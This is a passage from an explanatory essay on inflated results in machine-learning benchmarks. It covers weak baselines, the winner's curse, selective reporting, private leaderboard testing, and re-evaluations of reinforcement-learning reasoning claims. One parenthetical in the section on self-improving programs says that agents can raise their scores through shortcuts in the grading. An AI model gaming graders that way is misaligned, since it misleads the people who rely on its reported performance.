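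The tuning budget often mattered more than the choice of variant, so a worse variant could beat a better one if it had a larger budget. Lucic and colleagues point out that larger images and networks might reveal bigger differences between variants. Much of the same team then tested ways of stabilising GAN training in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018). *StudioGAN* (2022) provided common code for 30 GANs and found differences between complete systems. For instance, StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied images than BigGAN but of lower quality.

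The exaggeration was greatest in *metric learning*, where a network learns to place similar images close together, for example to find other photographs of the same bird species. One of the two classic training objectives, the triplet loss, takes an image, a second image of the same class at distance $d_{ap}$, and a third of a different class at distance $d_{an}$. It penalises the network by

$$\max(0,\; d_{ap} - d_{an} + m),$$

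so the third image has to be farther away than the second by at least the margin $m$. The other classic, the contrastive loss, works with pairs of images.

Many metric-learning papers reported accuracies more than double that of the contrastive loss and nearly 50% higher than that of the triplet loss. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper. That paper's implementation used only $N/2$ pairs from each batch of $N$ images, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied the scores.

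Some researchers also gave their own method a better starting point. One widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network, while competing methods used the older GoogLeNet. Before any metric learning, the closest match to a bird photograph was the right species 48.7% of the time with ResNet50 and 41.1% with GoogLeNet.

Musgrave and colleagues trained every method with the same network, tried 50 settings of each training objective and averaged ten runs. The table shows the percentage of images whose closest match belonged to the right class.

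| Training objective | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Best newer objective on that dataset | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |

"A Metric Learning Reality Check" calls the improvements since 2006 "marginal at best". That is fair for the bird dataset, where the contrastive loss came first, but too harsh for the car dataset, where the best newer objective made about a fifth fewer errors than the contrastive loss. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the newer objectives, because it uses the best of twelve, chosen after the results were known. Most of the reported progress still came from weak baselines, but some of it was real.

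*Domain generalization* is the problem of training a model on several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, so that it works on a kind absent from training, such as sketches. The obvious baseline, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools all the training data and minimises the average error. Researchers had proposed dozens of algorithms to improve on it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight of these algorithms on seven datasets. The paper tried 20 random settings per algorithm for each test domain and repeated the whole process, including the tuning, three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

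ERM averaged 67.0%, and CORAL, the best of the other algorithms, averaged 67.2%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing hyperparameters. ERM also outperformed the best published results on four popular datasets, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on one that includes photographs, cartoons and sketches. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and more varied training images for these comparisons than most earlier researchers had. They acknowledge that the same changes might improve other algorithms and that their result "does not refute prior work".

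On one dataset, the gap between algorithms still depended heavily on the choice of validation data. The IRM algorithm is meant to ignore clues that hold in only some of the training domains. On a set of coloured digits built to test this ability, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters using data from the training domains. When they used data from the test domain instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. That second method requires labelled data from the new domain, which may not be available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

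### Two rounds of graph networks

A *graph neural network* labels the points of a network, such as the articles in a citation network, by repeatedly combining information from each point and its neighbours. In one of the earliest and simplest designs, the *graph convolutional network* (GCN), layer $l$ computes

$$h_v^{l} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat d_u \hat d_v}}\, h_u^{l-1} W^{l}\right),$$

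where $h_v^l$ describes point $v$, the sum runs over $v$ and its neighbours, $\hat d_v$ is one more than the number of neighbours of $v$, $W^l$ contains the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. A newer design, GAT, learns how much attention to pay to each neighbour.

Researchers had usually compared graph neural network designs on one standard split of three citation datasets, training each design with a different procedure. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) trained four designs with the same procedure. On the standard split, GAT was best on two of the three datasets and GCN on the third. On another split of the same size, GCN was best on the two datasets where GAT had been best, and another design, MoNet, was best on the third.

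They then ran each model 20 times on 100 splits of each of eight datasets, expressed each score as a percentage of the best score on that split, and averaged the results. GCN came first with 99.4%, followed by MoNet with 99.0%, while GAT scored 95.9%. GAT's low average partly reflects rare failures. On one shopping dataset, 138 of its 2,000 runs scored below 40% accuracy, but its typical run was about as good as those of the other models, so someone who can discard failed runs has little reason to avoid it.

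Graph networks as a group still beat simpler methods that use only half of the information, but the published order among the newer designs did not hold. Logistic regression, which ignores the links between points, scored 80.6, and the better of two methods that use only the links scored 89.3.

Papers had also reported that *graph transformers*, in which every point can exchange information with every other, often did much better than graph networks. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, retuned GCN, GAT and a third older design, GraphSAGE, on 18 datasets. They varied the number of layers from one to ten and tried options that stabilise deep networks, such as adding each layer's input to its output. They retuned the transformers over the same ranges, and also tuned the settings that only transformers have. On 17 of the 18 datasets, one of the three older designs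 came first.

After retuning, GCN's accuracy on a network of products that people buy together rose from 89.7% to 94.0%, while the best transformer's rose only from 93.7% to 93.8%. Poor tuning of the baselines had created most of the gap between the two families. But on the eight datasets where linked nodes tend to have the same label, older designs such as GCN won by only 0.1 to 0.8 points, with five runs each. The results are therefore strong evidence against a large advantage for transformers, but they only weakly support the claim that the older designs are better. The tuned networks also contain parts that many earlier versions of the baselines lacked, so the results partly show that those parts matter more than the choice of family.

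*The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) concludes from the result that the accepted superiority of graph transformers should be "overturned". Luo and colleagues conclude more cautiously that earlier researchers may have overstated it. They tested only the labelling of individual points in a graph, and by October 2026 results across graph learning as a whole were mixed. In Ritzert's data, older graph networks led on 47.2% of datasets and graph transformers on 39.1%. Transformers had a slightly larger share on tasks that involve labelling whole graphs, such as molecules.

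Some graph datasets are poor tests of either family. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks*, ask researchers always to include a tuned baseline that ignores the links. On the Cornell dataset, Ritzert found that the best published score for such a baseline beat every other kind of method in 57.3% of the papers that used the dataset. That score may have appeared after some of the papers, so they did not necessarily overlook a known result, but rankings on Cornell are still a poor guide to which method makes the best use of links. Yet the group of older datasets that includes Cornell was gaining popularity, and 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers in Ritzert's comparison of dataset use reported results on that group.

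### Did the re-evaluators undertune the new methods?

When a new method loses in a re-evaluation, its inventors can object that the re-evaluators tuned it badly, as happened in one benchmark of optimizers. Some re-evaluations are much more open to this objection than others.

| Re-evaluation | Tuning of the newer methods | Effect on the published order |
|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | Same automatic search as the LSTM | Reversed on two datasets, roughly tied on the third |
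| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Mostly their inventors' settings | Often reversed for six of seven methods |
| Lucic and colleagues | 100 settings each | Differences shrank, with no consistent winner |
| Musgrave and colleagues | 50 settings each, with a shared batch size and a mostly shared learning rate | Large leads shrank to a few points at most |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 20 settings each | Average leads shrank to one point or less |
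| Shchur and colleagues | One search on two datasets, reused on the other six | Changed among graph networks, which kept their lead over simpler methods |
| Luo and colleagues | Same ranges as the older designs, plus their own settings | Reversed, often by less than a point |

It is useful to check whether re-evaluators matched or exceeded the new method's published performance. Melis and colleagues did so on the Penn Treebank, where their RHN and NAS models outperformed the published ones, but not on the character dataset.

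Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues mostly reused the inventors' settings, which could have made the comparison unfair to the inventors' methods if those settings were poor. They defend this choice by noting that they also used the same data, code and evaluation as the original papers. For SpectralCF, whose inventors had reported only one set of values, they also ran their own search. Inventors would have little reason to complain about settings they chose themselves, but finding out how good a method can be still requires a new search, which Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues planned in 2019 as future work.

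The check is harder to apply when re-evaluators change the network or the training procedure, because the published scores are no longer comparable. The shared settings may also suit some methods better than others, as they did in the optimizer comparisons. This happened in metric learning, where a newer objective called FastAP was among the worst on the bird dataset with batches of 32 images but caught up with the rest when Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 256. The number of hyperparameter settings tried can also favor some methods, since 20 random settings may be plenty for ERM but too few for an algorithm with several extra hyperparameters.

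The possibility that the new methods were undertuned casts more doubt on the reversals than on the findings that differences shrank. If a new method loses by half a point, slightly better settings could put it back in front. But to restore a claimed lead of 100% over the contrastive loss, tuning would have to nearly double the new method's accuracy relative to an equally well-tuned baseline. That is impossible on cars, where the contrastive loss already finds the right class 81.8% of the time.

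Inventors could settle many of these disputes by tuning their own methods under common rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz designed their test software for this, so that other researchers could add an algorithm in a few lines of code. An inventor who thinks 20 trials are too few could run more, but would have to give ERM the same number.

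## Choosing what to report after seeing the scores

Even if Cedar's inventors tune Birch as carefully as their own method, they can still mislead themselves by choosing among their scores. Suppose they build 20 variants of Cedar, all with a true accuracy of 92% on News, and test each one once. The scores scatter around 92% in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution, the best of $n$ such scores exceeds the true value by an average of

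$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

standard deviations. For 20 variants this is about 1.9, so the inventors would typically report 93.9% for a method that achieves 92%. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*: the best of several noisy scores tends to exceed its true value.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, with one point of noise |
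|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

Random error in a single score is as likely to hurt Cedar as to help it, and it averages out over many papers, but reporting only the best variant's score consistently favours Cedar. If Birch is exactly as good as the 20 Cedar variants and the inventors test it once, each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so a Cedar variant has the highest score with probability 20/21, or about 95%.

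Choosing the best-scoring variant can still be sensible. If the variants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of half a point, the best-scoring of the 20 will lead the average variant by about 2.1 points, of which 0.4 are real and 1.7 are luck. If the inventors test that variant again on new articles, its lead will shrink, on average, to the real 0.4 points.

### Where selection enters

In *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, Sauer (2025) defines this bias as a systematic departure from what neutral researchers would have concluded, in the direction the original researchers hoped for. It occurs only when the researchers have some idea which choices will favour their method and don't tell the reader that this influenced them. By this definition, a badly designed experiment that favours no method is unsound but not biased.

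The most obvious mistake is to choose a model by its test score. Keeping separate validation data doesn't help if a method's inventors check the test score, change the method and check again. Inventors usually do this only for their own method. During development they settle many details that later users will never see, but they use each baseline in its finished form.

Once researchers know the results, they can also drop datasets, switch metrics, or rewrite their claim to fit. If Cedar wins only on long documents, its inventors can present it as a method for long documents. Sauer cites a survey by Norel and colleagues (2011), who found that new methods came first less often in papers that used more metrics.

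Publishing only the experiments in which a new method wins distorts a whole field's results, even if every team reports its experiment honestly. If every new method is only as good as its baseline and each score has one point of noise, the published gains will still average 1.1 points. Inventors know they need a win to get published. The inventors of MBCdeg, a method for finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than another, wrote in a preprint that "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted". The final version omits this sentence.

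### One set of results, 288 rankings

To find out how much room such choices leave, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival on 18 datasets. (Nießl is Sauer's former name.) Moritz Herrmann had led the original comparison, which did not promote a new method. The team varied four choices:

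- the datasets: all 18, or one of eight subsets, such as those with few patients
- the metric: one that checks the predicted survival probabilities, or one that checks only whether the method puts patients in the right order of risk
- how to fill in a score when a method crashed (four options)
- how to combine the results across datasets (four options)

This gives $9 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 = 288$ rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and four others ranked second at best. The remaining method, which ignores everything about the individual patient, ranked third at best. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once.

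Anyone who tried all 288 combinations would notice that they were cheating, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who starts from the original choices, changes one at a time and keeps each change that helps a favourite method. This was enough for eight of the 13 methods to reach the best rank that any combination could produce. Eleven of the 13 needed no more than two changes.

Although any of eight methods could come first, the ranking isn't arbitrary. A method that uses only ordinary clinical information came first or second in about half of the combinations. Many of the differences in performance were also small, which ranks don't show. The metric and the datasets had the largest effects, and these choices partly change the question. For example, a doctor who wants to know which patients are at greatest risk needs a different metric from one who wants to know each patient's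 chance of survival. Once the metric and datasets were fixed, the other choices usually mattered much less.

The reanalysis measures how much a researcher could distort a ranking, but not how much this happens in practice. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) examined published methods in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*. They took two pairs of new methods, each pair designed for the same task, and tested each method in the experiment that the other's inventors had designed. Three of the four methods did worse than in their own papers, mainly because of the datasets.

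One of the three was PINSPlus, which sorts cancer patients into subtypes. In its inventors' experiment, it found groups with significantly different survival in 25 of 34 datasets and clearly beat its three rivals. In the experiment designed for a method called NEMO, it was among the three worst on the same kind of count. The 34 datasets covered all ten of NEMO's cancer types, and PINSPlus had found such groups for nine of them in its own paper. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from preparing the same kind of data differently.

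Nießl and colleagues don't conclude that the inventors of PINSPlus chose their data preparation to make their method win. Inventors know best how to use their own method, and they may have designed it for a particular kind of data. An experiment with four methods can't separate these explanations from bias. NEMO, by contrast, still beat the older methods in the PINSPlus experiment.

### Exploratory work presented as a test

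Herrmann and colleagues (2024) argue that most comparisons in machine learning are *exploratory* but that readers and authors treat them as *confirmatory*. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis using a design, both of which the researchers fixed in advance. Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces hypotheses. A team that invents a method changes it repeatedly in response to results, often on the same benchmarks that appear in the final table. The table then shows that the method can do well under conditions its inventors found, which is a good reason to run a confirmatory test.

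Herrmann and colleagues think conferences undervalue confirmatory studies that introduce no new method, but they don't want less exploration. They think conferences also undervalue experiments that explain why a method works. For confirmatory studies, they recommend comparing existing methods using datasets and rules chosen beforehand. The researchers should have about equal experience with every method. Herrmann and colleagues also warn against simply adding significance tests to the usual tables, because a test can't correct a biased design. Even a careful neutral comparison would provide only "rough" confirmation, because the population of datasets remains undefined.

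One response is to treat the experiments in a paper that introduces a method as illustrations only. Sauer thinks this is risky, because it could excuse lower standards while readers continue to treat the results as evidence. She proposes separating development from evaluation, as with training and test data. Once the inventors have finished developing the method, they would evaluate it again on new datasets, with other baselines and metrics, perhaps by reusing another team's published experiment. This is more useful than labelling the original experiments as illustrations, because it gives readers a score that the inventors could not have tuned the method towards. Sauer also suggests hiding the methods' names during the analysis, so that nobody knows which method each choice favours.

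### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators, LMArena, turn the votes into scores. If one model's score is $d$ points higher than another's, it should win a share

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the votes between them, leaving ties aside. A lead of 17 points corresponds to 52.4%.

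In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

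To show how much scores can differ by chance, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points, although elsewhere the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions.

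LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on how much variation Singh and colleagues assumed. LMArena's own analysis found that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlap. It denies favouring large companies, arguing that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy published in March 2024.

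A rough calculation supports LMArena on the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest score among 50 equally good versions would then be about $2.25 \times 6.3 \approx 14$ points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that differ in how much voters like them, and most of that gain would be real.

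But the objection holds even though the intervals overlap, because a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of noise. Even 11 points can make a difference of several places in the ranking. If the old votes still count, new votes also remove the bias only gradually, and about half of it would remain after another 3,000 votes.

The larger issue is that a company with 27 attempts competes against others with one. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" that companies use the site to find the version people like best. That is reasonable if the company then releases the version it tested. But the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was one that Meta had customised to appeal to voters. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly released version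 to the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for instance to three versions at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Readers would then know that the score might partly reflect luck, but not how many versions each company had tested.

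### Correcting the score of a tuned prompt

Developers often improve a language model's results without retraining it, by trying many prompts and keeping the best. If they report that prompt's score on the questions they used to choose it, the winner's curse applies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN. It starts once the search is over and the developer has a fixed shortlist of prompts:

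1. Take questions that the search did not use, and split them at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half, and give prompts with higher scores more weight.
3. Score the prompts on the second half, and average these scores using the weights.
4. Repeat with new splits (ten in the experiments) and average the results.

Within each split, SIREN never uses the same questions to set the weights and to calculate the reported score. It also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

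Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on mathematics and law questions, with two search methods and four search budgets. The best prompt's score exceeded their reference values by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. The best prompt's score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN.

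These figures exaggerate the winner's curse, because the reference values are for SIREN's weighted mixture of prompts, not for the best prompt. With the settings used, a prompt that gets 25% of questions right receives only about 5% more weight than one that gets 20%, so the mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they report for other methods are partly due to this difference in what is measured.

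A simpler method in the comparison picks the single best prompt on half the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten splits. Its scores were only 0.7 to 0.9 points below those of the best prompt on all the questions, and this gap is a better estimate of the winner's curse here. The model Yi-1.5, for example, got 19.6% of mathematics questions right with the default prompt. The best tuned prompt scored 21.4%, the simpler method gave 21.1%, and SIREN gave 19.3%. A developer who plans to use only the best prompt should rely on the simpler method, which indicates that tuning helped.

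### Programs that improve themselves against a benchmark

The problem is harder when a program searches in rounds. It proposes several changes to itself, tests them on a benchmark, adopts the best one and uses the result to decide what to try next. A *false promotion* is a change that the program adopts although it brings no real improvement. (Agents can also raise their scores through shortcuts in the grading, which is a separate problem.) Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, identify three causes of false promotions:

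- Picking the best of several candidates in a round favours lucky ones.
- Testing in many rounds gives chance more opportunities.
- Later candidates depend on earlier results from the same test examples, so the program can gradually fit itself to them.

Using new test examples in every round would remove only the last cause. Standard corrections for multiple tests handle the first two, but they assume that nobody used the test examples to design the candidates. Human researchers who reuse a benchmark violate this assumption too, although heavy reuse of ImageNet's test set doesn't seem to have changed the ranking of models much.

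Sun and colleagues' framework, REUSE, tells the program only which candidate it promoted in each round, if any, and never the scores. The test examples can then influence later candidates only through this list of decisions. With $K$ candidates per round, the number of possible lists before round $t$ that contain $p$ promotions is $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$. For any given list, the next candidates are the same whatever the test examples happen to be, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE corrects for all the lists that could have occurred, by allowing each comparison an error probability of

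$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

These probabilities sum to at most $\alpha$ over all rounds, lists and candidates, so the chance of making even one false promotion in the whole run is also at most $\alpha$. If the program received exact scores, there would be so many more possible lists that the test would be too strict to be useful.

REUSE compares each candidate with the current system using an exact, one-sided McNemar's test, and its allowances are already strict. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and eight candidates per round, a candidate in the first round has an allowance of 0.0016. In the tenth round, after two promotions, the allowance is about two in a billion.

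Sun and colleagues had a language model spend 200 rounds improving a program that predicts forest types from map data. They ran each promotion rule 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each promotion was a real improvement. The table gives the total number of false promotions and the average final gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Promotion rule | False promotions (2,000 test examples) | True gain | False promotions (10,000 test examples) | True gain |
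|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the candidates, if better than the current system | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Elite (keeps a population of good systems) | 89 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Same test, with the 5% divided equally among all comparisons | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

Elite's 89 false promotions were 20.7% of all its promotions, the highest share of any rule. REUSE made none, but with the smaller test set it made only about three promotions per run, compared with 13 for the rule that takes the best candidate, which ended with practically the same true gain. False promotions did little lasting damage in this task, so REUSE's advantage is knowing that each adopted change helped. That matters more to someone who wants to publish the changes as findings than to someone who only wants a good final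 program.

The error formula alone can't explain why REUSE gained so much more than the equally divided test on 2,000 examples. With eight candidates per round and the same overall error rate, REUSE's threshold is stricter than the equally divided test's from the first promotion onwards. REUSE's threshold would be looser if the program first used development data to choose a single candidate for each test, which the guarantee permits. The experiments also cover only one classification task, so they are stronger evidence that the guarantee works than that its drawbacks will usually be so small.

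## Re-evaluations of language models and agents

A finished program that predicts forest types from map data will normally give the same answer every time someone runs it on the same place. A language model often won't. It writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

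$T$ is the *temperature*, which the tester chooses. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T = 1$, the more likely one has a probability of 69% at $T = 0.5$, and the model almost always picks it when $T$ is near zero. A different token early on can change the reasoning that follows and the final answer. A language model's score therefore varies between tests even without retraining, in addition to any variation between training runs.

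The tester's other choices also change the score, including the wording of the prompt, the length at which the software cuts off an answer, and the way the grading program finds the final answer in the text. If the program looks for a number in a box and the model writes the number in an ordinary sentence, the program marks a correct answer wrong.

The usual metric is *pass@1*, the chance that a single try is correct, averaged over the questions. If the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, then for $n$ questions

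$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

Testers estimate it by having the model answer every question $k$ times. If the tries are independent, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{k n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i).$$

Most of this variance comes from questions that the model solves on some tries but not others. Questions that it always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to it.

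### Nine models and thirty questions

In early 2025, many teams published methods for making small language models better at mathematics. Most of them used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared how developers had tested their models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American mathematics competition. The conditions had little in common:

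| Model | Temperature | Longest answer allowed (tokens) | Tries per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMO | 0 | 32,768 | 1 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |

To find out how much such choices matter, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with about 7 billion. They ran each model with 20 seeds on AIME 2024, 40 questions from AMC 2023, and MATH-500 (500 questions). One answer on AIME changes a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

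The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the worst instability on the two small tests. Fifteen points is too high for a standard deviation. Even a model with a 50% chance on each of the 30 questions would have a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{0.25/30} \approx 9.1$ points, if its answers to different questions are independent. No standard deviation in the paper's main results exceeds 9.0, so the 15 points probably describe the gap between a model's best and worst runs. But a standard deviation of 5 points is enough to change a ranking, because two single runs of the same model would differ by more than 5 points nearly half the time.

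Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. This makes the score on those 30 questions much more precise, but it can't make up for having so few questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. A single run on 30 *new* questions of the same kind would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.287 \times 0.713/30} \approx 8.26$ points. Unlimited repetition would remove only the part that comes from the model's random draws, leaving

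$$\sqrt{8.26^2 - 4.8^2} \approx 6.7 \text{ points}.$$

Testing two models on the same questions cancels some of this error, as it does for classifiers.

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. Changing *top-p*, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. Omitting the markers that a chat model expects around a prompt lowered scores, as did tightly limiting answer length. Since the best settings differ between models, Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning them for each model. Testers who do this need to tune on questions outside the test, or the winner's curse will inflate the result.

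Hardware also seemed to affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same experiment on five computing clusters, one model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. Different processors round numbers differently, and a rounding error can change a token and with it the rest of the answer. Switching clusters is therefore partly like rerunning the model with a new random seed. If each cluster's score is an average of ten runs, the five averages would typically span about 3 to 6 points even if the hardware had no lasting effect. The 8-point range is therefore weaker evidence of such an effect than it first appears.

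They also compared two evaluation programs. One model scored 26.6 with both, while another scored 22.2 with one and 17.7 with the other. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so chance could explain that gap as well.

### Which gains from reinforcement learning survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one protocol, with ten runs on each of the small tests. Many of these models descend from DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained with reinforcement learning. Its developers had also trained small models to imitate R1's written reasoning, a technique called *distillation*. Other teams took the smallest distilled model and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The table shows how many points their versions gained over the distilled model, with standard errors calculated from the published standard deviations.

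| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Max | −1.0 ± 2.0 | −1.3 ± 2.3 | +1.7 ± 2.3 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 ± 2.9 | +0.4 ± 2.4 | +1.5 ± 2.2 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 ± 2.3 | +1.7 ± 2.6 | +1.0 ± 2.1 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 ± 2.4 | +1.7 ± 2.1 | +8.0 ± 2.0 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 ± 2.0 | +4.7 ± 2.0 | +7.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 ± 2.6 | +8.0 ± 2.1 | +4.7 ± 1.9 |

On re-evaluation, Open-RS showed almost none of its reported gains of 10 to 15 points. L1 was designed to give shorter answers, so its lack of improvement is no surprise. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR showed robust, significant gains across the tests, and that the improvements on AIME 2024 fell within the range of scores that the distilled model produced by chance.

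That range describes single runs. It suits a paper that ran its model once, but it is too strict for averages of ten runs, which vary about a third as much. Based on the standard errors, the evidence for a gain is nearly as strong for FastCuRL as for DeepScaleR. FastCuRL also raised the score on MATH-500 from 84.9 to 87.9 and on OlympiadBench, another large test, from 52.4 to 56.5. II-Thought's gain on AMC is too large to be explained by chance variation between runs, although it may be specific to those 40 questions. The re-evaluation is therefore stronger evidence that the gains are much smaller than claimed than that there are none.

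It also provides only mixed evidence of overfitting. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. But the distilled model's score also fell, from 28.7 to 22.3, because the newer test is harder. A better sign of overfitting is a gain over the distilled model that shrinks on the newer test. STILL-3's gain fell from 6.0 to 1.7, but that drop has a standard error of about 3.5. DeepScaleR's gain barely changed.

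Reinforcement learning improved scores much more in models that had not gone through distillation. On MATH-500, a method called Oat-Zero raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to 79.4. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 82.9. Open Reasoner Zero, another model trained with reinforcement learning, beat the corresponding instruction-trained model on five of six tests.

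The steadiest gains came from *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to copy worked solutions. OpenThinker raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 12.3 to 30.5 on AIME 2024 and from 7.3 to 26.0 on AIME 2025. But OpenThinker's solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, so its success depended on a model that had itself learned through reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that copying a strong reasoner was a safer choice for small models in early 2025 than the reinforcement-learning recipes then available, but it is not evidence that reinforcement learning fails in larger models or with better recipes.

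### Starting scores that were too low

A gain also looks larger if the tester underestimates the model's score before training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Without rerunning any experiments, they compared each paper's starting score with the model developer's official figure or with the results of Hochlehnert and colleagues in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. In most of the papers the starting score was much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the original model had in a better test.

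The most surprising of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when its rewards had nothing to do with the right answer:

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 |
| Random answers | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format | 16.4 |

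The paper reported a score of about 49% for the untrained model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, and two other teams also got about 64%. With 64.3% as the baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks to roughly 6 points and the gain from correct rewards to roughly 14. Training may have mainly taught the model to present its answers in a form that the grading program could read, which a better prompt could also have done.

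However, this subtraction uses scores from two different protocols. A better test might also have raised the trained model's score by 15 points, leaving the gain as large as before. Settling the question would have required testing both models in the same way, but the teams had not released their trained models. Chandak and colleagues therefore showed that the evidence for these gains was poor, but did not show that the gains were absent. They respond to this kind of objection by arguing that a higher score after training is not enough to show that the model reasons better if better test settings alone can raise accuracy.

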